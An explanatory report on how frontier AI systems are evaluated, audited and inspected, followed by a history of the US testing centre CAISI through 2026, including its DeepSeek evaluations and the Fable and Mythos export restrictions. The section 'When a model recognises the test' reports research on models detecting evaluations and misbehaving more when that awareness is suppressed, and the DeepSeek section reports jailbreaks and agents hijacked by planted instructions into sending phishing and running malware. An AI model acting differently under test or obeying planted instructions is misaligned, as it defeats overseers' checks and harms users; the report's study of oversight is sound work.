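# Government safety checks on AI systems: who runs them, who may inspect, and who checks the checkers

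## What a safety check is, and what makes a checker worth trusting

A safety check on an AI system is an outside or official examination of whether the system is acceptably safe. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Those companies test their own models before release, but they also want to release them, and they decide how much of what they learn to share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many details relevant to safety are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. So governments have set up testing bodies and private organisations have begun to work as auditors, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust them.

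### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. Such a test produces a finding about one model under particular conditions.

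An audit examines whether a company's controls and claims meet a stated standard. METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR started from Anthropic's argument and had to judge whether it was sound. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of frontier AI.

An inspection is an examination that an authority has a legal right to carry out, whether or not the company agrees. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). A plant operator whose government has signed a safeguards agreement cannot turn these inspectors away, whereas Anthropic could have declined METR's review.

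### Four questions to ask of any check

1. Who sets the standard? A company that writes its own threshold can arrange to pass. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI that was detailed enough to audit against.
2. Who runs the check, and with what access? A checker with a week and a chat window will find different things from one with a year and the company's files.
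3. Who sees the result, and who acts on it? Outside testers mostly work under private contracts, and developers have a large say in the timing, the scope and what the public gets to read.
4. Who checks the checker? If the checker were wrong, weak or biased, somebody would have to be in a position to notice.

### What each kind of access can reveal

The terms for a checker's access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI. With black-box access, a checker sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum that any audit needs, since the answers come from the actual system and show how it would behave in practice. One bad answer proves that a failure exists, but a run of good answers proves little because nobody can test every possible input. The checker will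 probably miss a flaw that only an odd phrase triggers. Unless the developer switches off its safety filters for the test, the checker will also struggle to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter blocked it. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access lets checkers examine the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the values the model computes while producing an answer. They can then calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. Checkers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether this brings back a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed.

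Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier on the model's internal values. If the classifier cannot predict whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is much stronger evidence than the conversations alone that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. There are many levels of grey-box access between black-box and white-box. For instance, an auditor might see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, which give steadier estimates than sampling one answer after another.

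Even complete white-box access doesn't show how the company built the model or why it decided to release it. To learn that, a checker needs training data, code, internal test results, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. These can show that a company skipped its own release procedure or released the model despite finding a problem, but the checker can't confirm from these sources alone that they are accurate. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but the value of such an attestation depends on the company's honesty.

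Companies have a reason to limit auditors' access, because an outsider who sees enough of a model's next-word probabilities can work out its size and some of its architecture, which is valuable to competitors. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure rooms at the company's premises, or through interfaces that run their analysis while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

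Practice was far from this at the start of 2026. The survey by Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, though a few government institutes had tried deeper access. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a form of access, and write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

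### How independence fails

A checker needs independence as well as access, because access is of little use to a checker who has a reason not to look for problems. Independence means freedom from the influence of those with a stake in the result, and it can fail in at least four ways.

The most familiar threat to a checker's independence is that the client pays. Brundage and colleagues point out that a rule against tying fees to findings doesn't remove this threat, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. In AI, the auditor may also hope to keep the access it needs to do its work. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a firm specializing in auditing them would find it hard to keep each client below that share.

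A government office does not depend on fees from the company it checks, but somebody appoints its head and can usually remove that person. An official who expects to be dismissed over an unwelcome finding may soften it without being told to. Abolishing the power of dismissal would not solve this, because it is also how the public gets rid of a bad checker. A lot depends on whether the person who holds that power has a stake in the results.

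Staff also move between checking bodies and the companies they check. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company next year has a motive to stay on good terms with it, and one who left last year may still own its shares. The standard remedy is a cooling-off period. But few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those hold equity in the companies that build them, so a strict rule could exclude almost everyone qualified. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees might work on narrow technical tasks and leave the lead role to others. They want any such departure from normal practice disclosed.

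Finally, the party being checked may control the evidence. This is probably the most serious failure for AI, because a checker's honesty does not protect against it. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which was the best that current practice achieved, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they spend months gathering direct evidence but still assume that their sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would miss undisclosed training runs.

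### Regulatory capture

A checker can gradually come to favour the industry even if none of these failures is flagrant. Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the usual starting point for discussing it is George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

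Producers are few and well informed, and each has a lot at stake, so they can combine to lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave office. Consumers are numerous and neither informed nor organised. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, sums up the argument by saying there is little doubt that producers win. This is worrying for frontier AI, which closely fits the description.

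Another essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. The first is that it claims too much, and the main example is the phrase "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight, but not as an absolute. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, American drug makers have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established companies can bear that cost far more easily than small ones. If Peltzman is right, an industry's gain from a safety rule does not show that it has captured the regulator, and to judge that one has to look at what the regulator does.

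### Who checks the checker

A second body that watches for capture could itself be captured, which calls for a third body, and so on without end. The worry goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz agrees that nobody has an infinite supply of guardians, but denies that enforcement is therefore hopeless.

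One of Hurwicz's replies is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are enough for every guard to be watched. Hurwicz says the circle works if being watched makes a person behave truthfully.

Guards who check one another can all miss the same violation if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a company hides a training run. A private auditor reads the company's file and finds nothing wrong. An accreditation body compares the auditor's work with the file and finds it careful. A government office reviews the accreditation body, and the auditor in turn reports on the government office. All of them may be honest and diligent, and the training run still stays hidden. Guard 1 in Hurwicz's example can see the treasure, but an AI auditor often relies on the company's own description of what it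 is auditing.

Suppose three checkers with separate evidence each miss a serious flaw one time in ten. All three will then miss it one time in a thousand. If they instead all depend on one file, and the file omits the flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it at least that often, and adding a fourth checker who uses the same file won't lower that minimum.

A circle of checkers can guard against laziness and bribery among its members, but it needs more than one source of information. At their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues ask for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies", along with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026 they judged this infeasible, and possible by late 2027 only if serious investment began soon.

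One of Hurwicz's examples suggests something simpler. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, so every level of oversight had failed. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, and he thinks they acted partly to advance their own careers. The sting didn't require pure motives, and it produced evidence that the agency's reports about itself could never have supplied. The need for such evidence also limits his other main reply, that voters can act as the top-level guardians by removing officials who tolerate abuse, because voters can only punish abuse that somebody has exposed.

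### When a model recognises the test

Even an independent checker with its own evidence assumes that a model behaves under test roughly as it will in use. That assumption now looks less safe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose parameters are public. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used them to find a direction in each model's internal values that separates the two situations. They then tested whether that direction couldSeparate real conversations from questions in a standard honesty test. It did so better than chance in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognized a test, so a checker who only reads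 answers would almost never notice.

A score of 0.7 is far from perfect, and test questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose. An internal signal also doesn't prove that behaviour changes, and the findings on behaviour conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and others in which doing so barely altered its answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in staged scenarios.

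Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of one frontier model's alignment because it no longer considered its own results reliable. The model had remarked too often that it was being tested.

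## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government's main tester of frontier models is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The office therefore depends on the administration in power, even for its name, which has changed twice since the start of 2025.

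### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute reached its first testing agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (RTTNews, 2026) describes the later agreements as an expansion of these. Companies took part voluntarily. They promised to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026).

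In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Officials said that dropping the word "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the centre permanent, said at a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept many of its earlier functions.

At the same hearing, Obernolte and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, disagreed about the centre's purpose. Obernolte valued its model evaluations because regulators of particular industries could use them. Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on writing standards, which he considers NIST's real strength. Both men favoured establishing the centre in law, but an office that mainly writes standards has much less need to inspect developers' models.

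### What the agreements allow

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre could test models before their public release and continue testing them afterwards. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

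Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that filters don't hide dangerous skills during testing. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

NIST's announcement does not mention access to a model's parameters, its training records or the company's staff. The centre could therefore learn much about what a model can do but little about how the company built it or what else the company was training. Methods that protect trade secrets might eventually give the centre more access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

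The larger gap is that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to act on the centre's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out. The centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration's restrictions took it offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the restrictions came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations had little influence.

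Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This is only limited evidence that CAISI found fewer, because companies decide what goes into those documents and CAISI may report its most sensitive findings privately.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three agreements from its website without explanation. A Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributed the removal to an instruction from White House officials. The article did not describe the agreements as cancelled, and in June the centre was still evaluating models internally.

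### Directors, publication and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and the Journal's sources gave a similar account.

If these reports are right, the White House dismissed Burns as head of a testing body over a quarrel with one of the companies that body tests. His successors would presumably conclude that they too could be dismissed quickly. Burns's past at Anthropic raised the usual worry about staff who move between companies and their checkers, but that worry applied equally before he started, and the reports give a different reason for his dismissal.

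Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, has been acting director since then. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its head two weeks earlier. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

In June, between these two departures, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a 2 June executive order on government access to new models. The Hindustan Times relies on unnamed sources for this account, but later events support it. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its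 research.

A government might have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help others do the same. But this does not seem to require a halt to all public assessments, because the centre could publish overall scores and withhold the methods of attack. Some officials read the order as part of a struggle over who would control model testing, and complained that the June executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

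OpenAI took the centre's side and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit was capable of sophisticated testing. He is in a position to know, but OpenAI also had a good deal to gain, because national security officials might judge a new model risky and slow its release, whereas the centre could not delay one. OpenAI's praise is therefore rather weak evidence that the centre's testing is strict.

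### The Super Intelligence Force and the new reporting line

On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news'*, kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

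On 4 October, Trump also announced a new body above the agencies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and his vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harms of too much regulation. Its charter also covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

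None of the members named in that account comes from the testing centre. They include an outside participant, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who had warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief showed that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for national security secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

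On 12 October Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA published the Reuters summary as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

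The Associated Press relied on two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Two unnamed sources are limited evidence, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. But The Information got its account from a serving White House official, who defended the move, so the claim of a closer tie doesn't depend on critics alone. A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was probably already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

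Some people see an advantage in this, arguing that staff who work closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. The White House official gave a similar explanation, saying that coordination with Commerce had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where decisions were made. Transformer's account of the Anthropic episode gives this some support, since a centre is of little use if it tests a model but has no part in the decisions that follow.

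Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though neither report describes a case in which this happened. The White House, which wants American AI to dominate, would now receive the findings first, and outsiders have no published reports to compare with what the testers wrote. The move could give the centre more influence while leaving the public unable to tell whether its advice has been softened. Requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would reduce this risk without moving anyone back to Commerce.

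### The evaluations of DeepSeek

Before the halt, the centre had published detailed evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

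Some of the results were clearly about safety. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted malicious instructions where AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, would come across them. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

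The second report, of 1 May 2026, covers a later model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single measure from many benchmarks, the centre used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

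p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then put ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 solves half. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old.

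The two sets of figures differ mainly because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, for example, it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. It fell much further behind on PortBench, a private test of translating software tools between programming languages, where it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On hacking challenges that the centre had assembled, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, although the centre estimated DeepSeek's figure from a sample of the tasks.

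Private tests are a reasonable way to catch a developer that has trained its model on the questions, but they also prevent outsiders from rerunning the test that produced one of the largest gaps. To limit the suspicion this invites, the centre committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly.

People still dispute whether such reports measure safety or serve trade policy. Much of the evidence that they serve trade policy comes from Lutnick, who greeted the 2025 report with the words "American AI dominates" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models and asked it to assess the state of international competition. The 2025 report includes prices and download counts, which have little to do with safety.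 The 2026 report covers capability and cost but includes no tests of safeguards.

On the other hand, a report written only to promote American products would probably have left out some of the centre's findings. In 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Whatever Lutnick wanted from the 2025 jailbreaking and hijacking results, they would also matter to anyone who builds on these models.

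The measurements look fairly careful, so the bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to examine and publish. American models appear in both reports mainly as the standard that DeepSeek fails to reach. Publishing an equally unflattering report on a leading American model would be a better test of the centre's independence, but the halt of June 2026 has made that impossible for now.

### The comparison with crash tests

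The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with federal car testing. One federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets the national safety standards that carmakers have to meet, runs cars with dummies inside into walls, and analyses and publishes the results.

The DeepSeek evaluations come closer to this than anything the centre does under its agreements. DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The centre ran it on rented cloud hardware, chose the tests and published the scores without needing DeepSeek's permission. It can't do the same with an unreleased American model, because only the developer has a copy. Even for DeepSeek, the centre had no required standard to apply, so its report could compare the model with others but not establish whether it was safe enough to use.

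Such a standard would also be hard to write today. A crash test imitates a known kind of accident, while an AI agent may go wrong at any point in a long series of steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing them, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

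### How much money the centre has

The Associated Press gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer gives about $15 million and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. The figures differ mostly in what they count. Congress appropriated $10 million. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, and Transformer includes half of it in this year's total.

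Multiplying out the ratios gives about $80 million for the UK institute on the Associated Press figures and a little under $90 million on Transformer's. The two outlets therefore roughly agree about the UK, and the lower of their American figures is the centre's regular budget. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times the centre's staff, but that the centre has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The shortage of money probably limits the number of models the centre can examine closely more than the quality of each examination.

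### What the bills in Congress would change

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has the most modest aims of the bills. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, because the department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

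Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had gone further in early June, when they issued a draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre would evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, but the guidelines and standards it developed would remain voluntary. Another section would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it also restricted state AI laws, and in July its sponsors had still not introduced it as a whole.

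A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, and a more secure future might help it recruit. It is less clear that either measure would have prevented the events of 2026. Congress would have to protect the director's tenure to stop the White House from dismissing a director after four days, and it would have to require the centre to publish to prevent a halt in publication. Neither provision appears in Transformer's or FedScoop's account of the two texts. Companies would not have to change or withhold a model because of the centre's findings.

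On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would create such a duty but assign the testing to the National Security Agency. Developers would have to let the agency examine powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give an official tester real power over releases for the first time, but an intelligence agency is even less likely than the centre to show the public its results.

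Meanwhile, the administration has been working on an arrangement that relies on the companies. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House safety accord. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Reuters report on the meeting, which CNA published as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not mention the centre.

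## Government tests and the release of new models in the United States, 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could show the government their most capable models before release. By the end of that month his administration had used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market and had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The voluntary scheme was not yet ready, and there was no published standard for what either company's models had to pass.

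### Executive Order 14409

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Its third section covers new models and gave three agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The process has four steps.

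1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
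3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The order calls for safeguards on the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

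The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order.

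A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Trump had planned to sign on 21 May but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so the shorter window was probably the industry's main gain.

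The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. The order did not require them to publish the benchmark or the threshold, and they may have finished both in secret. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

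On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

The government had already had a chance to test them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the British testers had made progress towards one.

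At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Bloomberg saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and reported that it threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, republished by News Times, 2026). Reuters also saw the letter and reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).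 The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

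Mayer Brown has fairly serious doubts about this. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Lutnick had also used a regulation about particular countries to restrict every foreign national in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

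The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" the government had mentioned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

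Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. It had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to check it.

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable stayed blocked although it was more heavily guarded, perhaps because it was meant for the public. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

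By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

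### How much the tests counted

The best evidence on how the government made its decision is the public testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. S&P Global (2026) reports that a House committee questioned him in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

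When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler said such assessments were the job of the department's testing centre, CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic writes that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, and the centre did want a ban, the quality of the old safeguards was probably not its reason. The centre might have tested the old safeguards only after the letter, or it might have been worried about the underlying model. It could clear this up by publishing its assessment, but officials told it in June to stop publishing.

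Anthropic faced a ban three days after the launch, despite weeks of government testing beforehand. The later tests, the company's promises, or both may have helped to lift the ban, but Lutnick did not explain how much weight he gave to each. His public statement, which Fox Business quotes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers only to the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

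### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is less well documented because nobody sent the company a legal order. On 26 June it announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request. The company had told the government which partners were taking part.

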